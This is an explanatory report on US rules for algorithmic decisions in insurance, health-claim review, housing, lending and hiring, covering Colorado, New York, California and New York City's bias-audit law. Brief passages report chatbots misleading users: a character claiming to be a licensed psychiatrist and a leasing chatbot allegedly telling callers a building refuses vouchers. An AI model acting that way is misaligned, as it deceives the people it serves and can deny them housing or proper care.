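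Some departments are going beyond the questionnaire. Connecticut has proposed that insurers keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt its unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). California asked insurers in November how they use AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*).

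### Colorado's rules on outside data

Colorado passed a law on insurers' algorithms in 2021, separate from its general law on automated decisions. SB 21-169 covers data from outside the traditional application, such as credit scores, shopping habits, education and court records, and the models that use it. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data or model correlates with a protected trait such as race, the result is disproportionately bad for people with that trait, and the harm exceeds what the actual cost of insuring them would reasonably explain.

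Suppose a car insurer's model charges Hispanic drivers 15 percent more on average, and their claims cost 5 percent more. The higher claims explain about a third of the gap, and the insurer would have to account for the rest. If their claims cost 15 percent more, the model would probably pass. Colorado goes further than traditional insurance law, which looks at whether each factor predicts claims, but it still lets an insurer charge a group more when that group's claims cost more.

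The commissioner applies the law through rules for one type of insurance at a time. The first governance rule took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and since 15 October 2025 an amended version has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans. Home and renter's insurance appear to have no such rule yet, so a renter who questions a quote would have to rely on Colorado's older insurance laws.

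Colorado's requirements were already more prescriptive than the NAIC's in 2024, according to InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024). Insurers in Colorado must keep an inventory of their outside data and models, document changes to it, assess vendors and describe how they test for unfair discrimination. They must also send the state an annual compliance report signed by an officer. An insurer that uses no such data or models can instead file a statement saying so.

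The governance rule leaves the choice of test to the insurer. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance drafted a second rule with a specific test for life insurance, which it does not appear to have finalised. The draft had these steps:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address, because it usually does not collect this information.
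2. It compares approval rates between groups, after adjusting for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy.
3. If a gap is statistically significant and at least five percentage points wide, it investigates which outside data contributed.
4. It makes a similar comparison of the premiums that approved customers pay.

If the insurer approved 80 percent of white applicants and 74 percent of comparable Black applicants, it would have to go on to the third step. At 76 percent it could stop, even though a four-point gap at a large company might affect thousands of people. The estimates of race, based on names and neighbourhoods, also put some people in the wrong group, which tends to make a real gap look smaller. But without a required method, each insurer can pick the test it expects to pass, and the state cannot easily compare the results.

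### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own guidance, Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024. The letter covers underwriting and pricing, but not claims, in every line of insurance, whereas Colorado's governance rule covers three lines. Like the NAIC's bulletin, the letter interprets existing law and creates no new offence.

New York's test resembles the three-stage test courts use in housing cases, but the insurer must apply it to its own data and models. Even if the insurer has a good explanation for a gap between groups, it must look for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets its business needs, and switch if it finds one. Colorado's statute has no equivalent to this last step.

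In the car insurance example, even if a New York insurer showed that claims explained the whole 15 percent gap, it would still have to check whether another variable, such as recorded mileage, could replace the credit score, predict claims about as well and narrow the gap. New York's approach is more likely to improve the model, but Colorado's makes it clearer when an insurer has done enough testing.

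New York also gives individual customers more information. When an insurer turns someone down or charges more because of outside data, it should give the specific reasons and identify the source of the data. It cannot withhold this information because a vendor's formula is secret. A similar rule for tenant screening could have helped Mary Louis, who sued SafeRent in Massachusetts.

### Limits on AI in health-claim denials

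Some states have passed laws against letting software decide that a patient does not need treatment. These laws apply to utilisation review, in which insurers decide whether care is medically necessary.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (in force since January 2025) | Only a licensed clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Department of Managed Health Care for most health plans; Department of Insurance for other health insurers |
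| Texas, SB 815 (September 2025) | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part | Texas Department of Insurance |
| Maryland, HB 820 (October 2025) | AI tools must take account of the patient's own records and may not deny care | Maryland Insurance Administration |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (mid-2026) | A medical director must review each denial and exercise independent judgement | Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions |

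A requirement for a human decision is easy to satisfy on paper. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program that matched tests to diagnoses, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the program was a simple way to speed up payment and did not use AI. A doctor signed every denial, so a rule that only required a signature would not have helped. Arizona's wording is better on this point, and an examiner could check compliance by asking for the times when doctors opened and closed each file.

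These laws also leave out many patients. Many employers pay their workers' health claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules, and they cover most workers with health insurance through a job. Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal programme for older people, answers mainly to federal regulators. The best-known lawsuit over an algorithm and denied care, filed by patients' families against UnitedHealth in 2023, concerns Medicare Advantage.

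### Why public penalties are rare

In 2025 Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement of the bulletin, and there still appears to be none in December 2026. Regulators have also announced no fines under Colorado's algorithm rules or New York's circular.

Insurance departments impose large penalties for bad claims handling. In 2014 California's commissioner ordered PacifiCare, a health insurer that UnitedHealth had bought, to pay about $173.6 million for more than 900,000 violations. Examiners had found lost records, wrong payments and late responses after the company changed its systems following the takeover. The case involved ordinary software, but a department might be able to impose similar penalties over a faulty claims model. Such cases can take years, though. The examination began in 2007, and the company then fought the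 2014 penalty in court.

The lack of AI cases is partly because the questionnaire is new. Few departments will fine a company over its answers while they are still revising the questions. Regulators most want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI", the insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff said in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*.

Some of the results are also confidential. State laws generally protect an examiner's working papers, partly so that insurers will hand over trade secrets and partly because rumours about a company's finances could drive customers away. Final examination reports are often public, but a separate questionnaire need not lead to a report. The NAIC instructs regulators to keep the answers confidential under their state's law and to cite the relevant protections when they send the questions. An insurer can therefore change a model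 after a regulator's questions without any public announcement.

Because of this secrecy, a customer who paid too much may never learn that the regulator found a problem, and other insurers cannot learn from the mistake. Attorneys general work more openly. In January 2025, for example, the Texas attorney general sued Allstate, accusing it of secretly collecting driving data through mobile phone apps and using the data to set prices.

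## What will Colorado's rules require of automated decisions?

From 1 January 2027, companies that use software to help decide who gets a home, a job or a loan in Colorado will have to explain each refusal, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider. They will not have to check whether the software discriminates. A 2024 law would have required that, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and his office finished the detailed rules about six weeks before the start date.

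### The law that never applied

In 2024, Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the country, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data and likely harms.

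Businesses complained that the law was too complex and would hold back innovation. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* reports that legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. It also reports that Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to write a replacement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law that summer, after the AI company xAI sued to block it. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

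The new law leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. It focuses on what a company must tell people after a bad outcome.

Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of never testing its models for disparate impact. Colorado's 2024 law would have required lenders to check for it without waiting for a regulator to ask. From 2027, a Colorado lender won't have to test its model, as long as it meets its obligations to each person it refuses. Discrimination is still illegal under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and using software is no defence. But it takes hundreds of decisions to show that a model rejects one group more often than another, and a refused borrower sees only the decision in their own case.

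The dropped duties also had weaknesses. A company could have written an impact assessment that met the requirements without changing its practices, and the people it turned down would probably never have read it. But the attorney general could have requested the assessment.

### One refused applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment in Aurora, Colorado, in January 2027. A screening program scores her 41 out of 100, partly because it added another woman's eviction to her file, and the landlord rejects her.

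The decision on her application is "consequential", Colorado's term for a decision on access to housing, work, education, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. An offer on worse terms can count too. If the landlord had accepted her but demanded a deposit so large that she could not move in, she would have the same rights.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires clear notice before a company uses covered software, so the company should have notified her before the program scored her. A prominent public posting is enough, such as a link beside the application form. She has no right to refuse the scoring, so in practice her only alternative is to apply elsewhere.

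Within 30 days of turning her down, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. The landlord must also tell her about her rights and how to find out the software's name, who developed it and where its data came from.

The law leaves the details of these explanations to the attorney general. His office published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), on 11 August and has revised it since, so some details may have changed. Under that draft, the landlord must give the main reasons for the refusal, and citing "internal standards" is not enough. If a score was a main reason, the landlord must disclose the score and the data behind it. A landlord who cannot explain how the software influenced the decision has broken the rule. Mary Louis's landlord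 in Massachusetts would have struggled to comply, because SafeRent did not tell landlords how much each factor counted.

Many renters could get less than this. A landlord who rejects someone because of a tenant-screening report already has to send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. That notice identifies the screening company but need not give the landlord's reasons. Under the August draft, a landlord could use the federal notice in place of the Colorado explanation if it also covered the applicant's rights and how to get more information. The woman in Aurora would then have to ask for her data to find the eviction.

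When she asks, the draft entitles her to her score and every input about her. She can correct the eviction record because it is a fact, but not her score of 41, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. If the landlord got the record from someone else and has no documents to support it, her word is enough under the draft to establish that it is wrong. She can then ask the landlord to decide again using the correct data.

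She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, look at the available primary evidence, such as her references, and not default to the software's answer. The August draft adds that the reviewer cannot use ADMT to help and should, where feasible, be independent and not have made the original decision.

Companies must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, for example through the loss of a lease. For a store credit card, the reviewer need only confirm that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the cut-off, which doesn't help an applicant who thinks the cut-off itself is unfair.

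The landlord would have to record when the review took place, what evidence the reviewer had and why they upheld or changed the decision. These records would expose reviews as brief as the 1.2 seconds per claim that Cigna's doctors spent.

The biggest weakness for renters is the delay. The landlord has 30 days to send the explanation and, under the draft, another 45 to finish the review, so the woman in Aurora could wait 75 days. The draft would suspend a refusal during the review "where possible", but by then the landlord will probably have let the apartment to someone else. The review helps much more when a landlord declines to renew a lease, because the tenant still lives there, or when a lender refuses a loan, because it can usually make the loan later.

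### When does a score count?

All these rights apply only if the software "materially influenced" the decision. Under the law, its output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

Few landlords let software decide alone. Suppose the manager in Aurora saw the score of 41, then checked the applicant's pay slips, found that she earned slightly less than the building's minimum income and rejected her. The score may have influenced that decision a lot, a little or not at all.

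Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways to handle such cases and asked the public to choose:

| | Broad option | Narrow option |
|---|---|---|
| When a factor is too small to count | Its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other evidence mattered more | The software's output can still count | The output may not count |
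| How a company can show that the output did not count | For example, the manager recorded a decision before seeing the score | The manager reviewed substantial other evidence that supported the decision, understood it and had authority to decide |

Under both options, if software scored the person, the manager looked at the score and the decision matched it, the office would presume that the score mattered unless the company showed otherwise. The landlord in Aurora would probably owe an explanation under the broad option, but the pay slips might be enough to avoid one under the narrow option.

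A revised draft on 6 October took the narrow option. The office adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for people who run hiring. The final rules keep the presumption, but an employer whose recruiter saw an applicant's score can rebut it by showing that the recruiter weighed other evidence, had enough time to do so and was free to overrule the software.

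The presumption should make companies keep better records, but it takes effect only once the attorney general investigates. Until then, each company decides whether the rules cover its software. A landlord who wrongly concludes that his manager decides independently of the software will send no explanation, and the applicant may never learn of a score they could complain about.

### What developers must hand over

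A landlord can explain a score only if the company that built the software cooperates. From January, developers must give each deployer:

- a statement of the software's intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as they know them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review
- the information the deployer needs to explain its decisions

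Developers must also tell deployers about significant updates and keep records for three years. The August draft extended the paperwork requirements to companies that build a product on someone else's model, which would have to collect the original developer's documents and pass them on.

The duty to disclose "known limitations" gives developers a reason not to test their software for bias, since those that never test have little to report. In August the attorney general's office asked whether the rules should make developers disclose their tests and results, or admit that they had done none. Such a rule would restore a small part of what Colorado lost along with the 2024 law. A landlord choosing between two screening programs, for example, could see which company had tested its product for bias.

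The office also asked who should notify applicants when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The agency often deals with the applicant directly, while the employer makes the decision, so each could assume the other will send the notice.

### Tools and industries outside the law

The law excludes everyday technology such as calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters, along with tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative work. It also excludes advertising, search, routine scheduling and fraud prevention. The scheduling exclusion does not cover software that books viewings if it also affects who can rent.

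The law excludes general chatbots if nobody intends to use them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use. A small landlord who pastes ten rental applications into one and asks which tenant to choose does intend such use, so the law would probably cover him. The chatbot's developer would owe him no documents, because it never marketed the product for screening tenants. He would then have to explain a choice without being able to find out how the software made it, so he would be safest reading the applications himself.

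Large parts of two industries are also exempt. Hospitals, clinics and health plans covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA mostly have to give patients only a general notice that they use such technology. They must explain more when software helps decide who gets financial assistance, and the full law applies to their hiring. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of outside data count as complying when they sell and manage insurance. That includes home and renter's insurers, which do not yet appear to have a rule on algorithms. However, the new law lets the insurance commissioner write rules on what insurers must tell customers.

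### One enforcer

A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer or transaction separately. A landlord who sent no explanation to 50 rejected applicants could face up to $1 million in penalties.

The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation if he thinks a fix is possible. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement ends for all companies on 1 January 2030.

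District attorneys can normally enforce the consumer protection act, but not this part of it. Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice or a refused review. They can still sue for discrimination under existing law, where developer and deployer may share the fault, and the new explanations could help them. A voucher holder who receives her score and the data behind it would start her case with evidence that Louis did not have.

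The attorney general's office is the law's only enforcer, and the legislature gave it $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The office can use its other consumer protection staff, but $46,190 is a tiny budget for a law that covers landlords, lenders and employers across the state. Most violations will probably come to light through complaints, and applicants who never got a notice are unlikely to complain.

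The law also requires the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, on the cases he has filed and the cure periods he has offered. Legislators put this duty in the same subsection as the cure period, so both end on the same day. Unless they change that, the public will get only two reports.

Early enforcement looks likely to be light. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. But Weiser has served two terms, the most Colorado allows in a row, and the successor voters chose in November takes office in January 2027, within two weeks of the law taking effect. The new attorney general can enforce the law more strictly or leave it largely unused.

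### What business and consumer groups wanted

At the office's hearing on 26 October, business groups in technology, banking and other industries pressed it about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the most detailed business objections. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules came out. He pointed out that a promise of restraint in enforcement does not bind anyone, and asked the office to write it into the rules if it could not move the date. This was a fair point, since a change of attorney general was weeks away.

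The Chamber supported the narrow option on material influence but wanted to remove part of the presumption. It objected to presuming that a score was influential if the decision was "consistent with the outcome" the software suggested. The presumption would then cover a careful manager who reached the same answer independently, and more accurate software would trigger it more often. The reasoning is sound, but the company knows how its manager reached the decision and the applicant does not, so it seems reasonable to require a company that uses the score to produce that evidence.

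The Chamber also wanted companies to describe their data sources by category, so the applicant in Aurora would learn only that her eviction record came from "public records" or a "consumer reporting agency". She needs the source's name, because otherwise she can correct the landlord's copy but the next landlord will buy the same wrong record. The October draft required much more detail. If someone else held the data, the company had 15 days to list every third party that possessed or controlled it. That could be hard for a landlord with 20 apartments, who may have no idea which companies supplied his screening vendor.

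The Chamber argued that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates and then cheat it. A person can learn little about a formula from one applicant's score, although a group that collected thousands of scores and their inputs could learn more. Lenders already disclose credit scores to people they turn down, and they still use credit scoring.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the draft rules a positive step but argued that they were too weak. Its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. EPIC filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. In comments on the rules in July, EPIC (2026) cited the federation's earlier call for regulators to make lenders look for less discriminatory algorithms.

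The attorney general could hardly have granted that last request. He can fill in the details of the rights that SB 26-189 created, but legislators had just removed the broader duty to guard against discrimination. The advocates' concern about avoidance is more practical. Under the narrow option, a company can avoid the law by having an employee review each file and recording that they did. A real review would help applicants more than a letter about a score would, but if the employee merely approves what the software recommends, applicants get neither.

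### The chatbot law

The attorney general's office wrote rules at the same time for a second law, the Chatbot Safety Act (HB 26-1263), which the legislature passed in May 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies that offer conversational AI to the public to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

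The August draft addressed several problems that other states have raised in court. Kentucky complained that Character.AI had relied on the date of birth users typed in. Under the draft, a user's own statement could not be the only age check. Minors would see a permanent notice that they were talking to AI. Adults would see the notice at the start of their first conversation each day and at least every three hours in a long one, unless it stayed on screen throughout.

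The law also bans companies from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed health professional, therapist or lawyer. To judge whether a company broke this ban, the office would consider whether it had controls to stop users from creating characters with names like "therapist" or "doctor", and to stop replies that would similarly mislead a reasonable user. Both kinds of control would be relevant in a case like that of "Emilie", the character that told a Pennsylvania investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist. Colorado would not have to argue over whether the company was practising medicine.

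Operators must report to the attorney general every year. The draft required operators to include the number of times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service and the total number of conversations in the same period. These reports could provide some of the evidence on frequency that the states suing OpenAI need.

A leasing chatbot could fall outside both Colorado laws. Under the draft, a chatbot that handles limited tasks, such as scheduling appointments, is exempt from the Chatbot Safety Act if it cannot produce sexual content or discuss self-harm. If it only answers questions, it is probably not making the consequential decisions that the other law covers. A chatbot that wrongly tells every caller that a building refuses housing vouchers, as Harbor Group's allegedly did, would therefore still fall under civil rights and general consumer law.

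### California's rules start on the same day

California's rules on automated decisions, which the state wrote under its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer companies and fewer tools than Colorado's law but give some people more choice. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Those with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
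| Tools covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that replace or substantially replace human decisions |
| Areas covered | Housing, work, education, finance, health care, insurance, essential government services | Housing, work, education, finance, health care |
| Notice before use | A short public notice | A detailed notice, including the data used, the human's role and the alternative process |
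| Choice | Human review after a refusal, if commercially reasonable | A right to opt out, or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision |
| Wrong data | A right to correct it | No specific right in these rules, though the privacy law has a general one |

The threshold for tools makes the biggest difference. In California, software falls outside the rules if a human knows how to interpret its output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. If the manager in Aurora were in Sacramento, her check of the pay slips would probably take the score outside the rules.

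CCIA (2026), the trade group for computer and communications companies, complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. Colorado's attorney general has since closed much of that gap by choosing the narrow option. The evidence a company can use to rebut Colorado's presumption of coverage closely resembles California's test for human involvement. The remaining difference is that a Colorado company that used a score is presumed covered and has to show that a person made the decision independently.

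Colorado's law also covers smaller businesses than California's rules do. A landlord with 40 apartments would usually be too small for California's rules, but Colorado's law applies even to a landlord with one tenant.

California also makes an exception for hiring. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. To rely on that exception safely, an employer has to test its software, while Colorado no longer requires testing.

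## What has New York City's law on hiring tools achieved?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the kind of testing that Colorado dropped. Employers must have certain hiring tools checked for bias every year and publish the results. They have posted more than a hundred of these checks online, but most employers have published nothing, and nobody can tell whether hiring has become fairer. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, relied on complaints that often never reached it. State auditors called its enforcement ineffective in December 2025, and the department promised improvements.

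### Which tools and employers the law covers

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and DCWP began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of draft rules. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law applies to software that gives a job applicant a simple result, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's rules, reproduced with the statute in New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), limit this to employers who do one of three things:

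- rely on the software's result alone
- give the result more weight than any other factor
- use the result to overrule a conclusion they reached in another way

An employer needs an audit if it weights a software-generated résumé score at 40 percent, an interview at 30 percent and a written test at 30 percent, because the software's score counts more than either of the others. If the employer weights all three equally, it doesn't need an audit, although the same software still helps decide who gets the job.

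The rules also cover only tools whose inputs and weights were at least partly chosen by a computer. A hiring tool falls outside the law if the employer's staff chose them all by hand, as staff at the student lender Earnest did for its refinancing model.

The law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to one. It also covers employment agencies in the city. An employer needs an audit if it uses a tool to screen applicants at any stage or to choose employees for promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that an employer doesn't need one for software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. A tool that mostly invited men to apply could therefore fall outside the law.

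### What employers have to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DCWP does not need to approve the auditor. Vendors often arrange an audit that several customers can use, but the legal duty stays with the employer, which may know little about how the tool works.

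The employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website, with the date it started using the tool. It must keep the summary up for six months after it last uses the tool.

Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A commuter from New Jersey who applies for the same job has no right to this notice. Employers can give the notice in a general statement on their website, so an applicant who goes straight to the application form may never see it.

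The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but DCWP's rules don't require employers to offer one. Other laws may, for example for a disabled applicant. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the notice provision by describing it as a right to "opt out".

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so fines for a full year could reach about $547,000. Missing notices are also separate violations, but Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether to count them by applicant, job posting or system. Applicants cannot sue over a missing audit or notice.

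### Calculating the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If software picks 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 90 of 300 female applicants for interview, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

1. The selection rate for men is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 percent.
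2. The selection rate for women is 90 ÷ 300, or 30 percent.
3. The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Women therefore got interviews three-quarters as often as men. The auditor must do the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women and Black men, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants reasonably well overall and still reject Black women too often.

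Federal agencies have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb in hiring cases. Under this "four-fifths rule", they generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of disparate impact, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. The employer in the example falls below 0.8, but would have reached it exactly if the software had picked six more women.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.75 ratio and keep using the tool. One of the sample audits in DCWP's rules covers an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The rules use this example only to show employers how to lay out the figures.

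There is a reasonable case for having no pass mark. The 0.33 in DCWP's example comes from only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, so a few different scores would have changed it a lot. Even with thousands of applicants, a low ratio can have a lawful explanation. But an employer that publishes a bad result gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit and gets nothing in return. Wright and colleagues suggest that company lawyers may consider it safer to break the law by publishing nothing.

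### What the audits miss

Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can be a poor guide to who gets an interview, because employers often want only the highest scorers.

In this invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer interviews the 100 people with the highest scores:

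| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish an impact ratio of 1.00 on its website, indicating that men and women did equally well, even though four out of five people it interviewed were men.

Missing data about applicants is a more common problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

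The auditor has to publish the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the calculation. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 women applied without stating their sex. If the software rejected them all, counting them would lower the selection rate for women to 90 out of 400 and the impact ratio to 0.56. If it picked them all, counting them would raise the rate to 190 out of 400, which is higher than the rate for men. The published 0.75 could therefore be far off in either direction.

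Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure was 28 percent.

When applicants' race or sex is unknown, DCWP does not let auditors estimate it, although Colorado's draft test for life insurers used estimates of race. If an audit lacks this data for most applicants, estimates with a stated margin of error would probably be more useful than leaving those applicants out.

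The audit may not reflect the employer's own hiring either. The rules let auditors pool data from many companies that use the same tool, even if those companies hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or is new to the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may explain the match. An applicant to JetBlue cannot tell from the audit how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

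If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no standards. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In at least one of those audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats real people.

The law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity. An auditor does not have to check whether a tool rejects older, disabled or pregnant applicants more often, or whether it picks good workers. A program that chose at random from a large number of applicants would do very well on impact ratios.

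Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids misleading ratios based on very few people, but it often leaves out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

### The "Null Compliance" study

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were following the law in its first few months. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

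| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5 percent of the employers sampled had published an audit, and 3 percent had posted a notice. Most of them were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so these figures may not apply to shops, restaurants or warehouses.

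It is tempting to conclude that the other 95 percent were breaking the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can know that from a website. An employer with no published audit may be in any of these positions:

- It does not use a covered tool.
- It uses one and has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not apply to its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
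- It has the results and has decided not to publish them.
- It tells applicants about the tool by email or post instead of on its website.
- It has posted the documents where the students could not find them.

Some of these are legal and some are not, and the researchers had no power to see the employers' records. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". Nobody can calculate what share of employers comply, either, because nobody knows how many use a covered tool.

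The researchers then contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, since an employer can avoid the law's requirements by giving the software's score a little less weight. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which is a clear effect of the law but does not make hiring more transparent.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Most tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may be keeping them private. There is some evidence for the second explanation. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Bias auditors told them that many of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers concluded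 that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing.

Results were more mixed in the larger collection of audits by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53 percent of audits had at least one group with a ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios and counts toward that figure if just one is low, so the result is closer to the earlier finding than it seems. Still, some employers have evidently been willing to publish results that could be used against them.

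### How complaints got lost

In June 2025 DCWP's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She said her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department preferred to educate employers.

DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool, state its type and explain the suspected violation. Applicants who never got a notice can rarely do that. Colorado's law has the same weakness.

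In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that many callers reached the wrong agency and that one was told to complain to the employer. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. The low number of complaints Mayuga reported was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. DCWP had not tried to find out why the number was so low.

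### The 32 companies

The Comptroller's staff also repeated a DCWP review of 32 companies' published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

The state auditors counted 17 potential violations, and no tribunal has ruled on them. But findings by Gerchick and colleagues make that count plausible. In 86 percent of the audits they collected, the researchers could not find the date when the employer started using the tool. Employers have to publish that date, though some may have put it elsewhere on their websites. Only 13 of the 25 reports the researchers found from 2023 had a follow-up from 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

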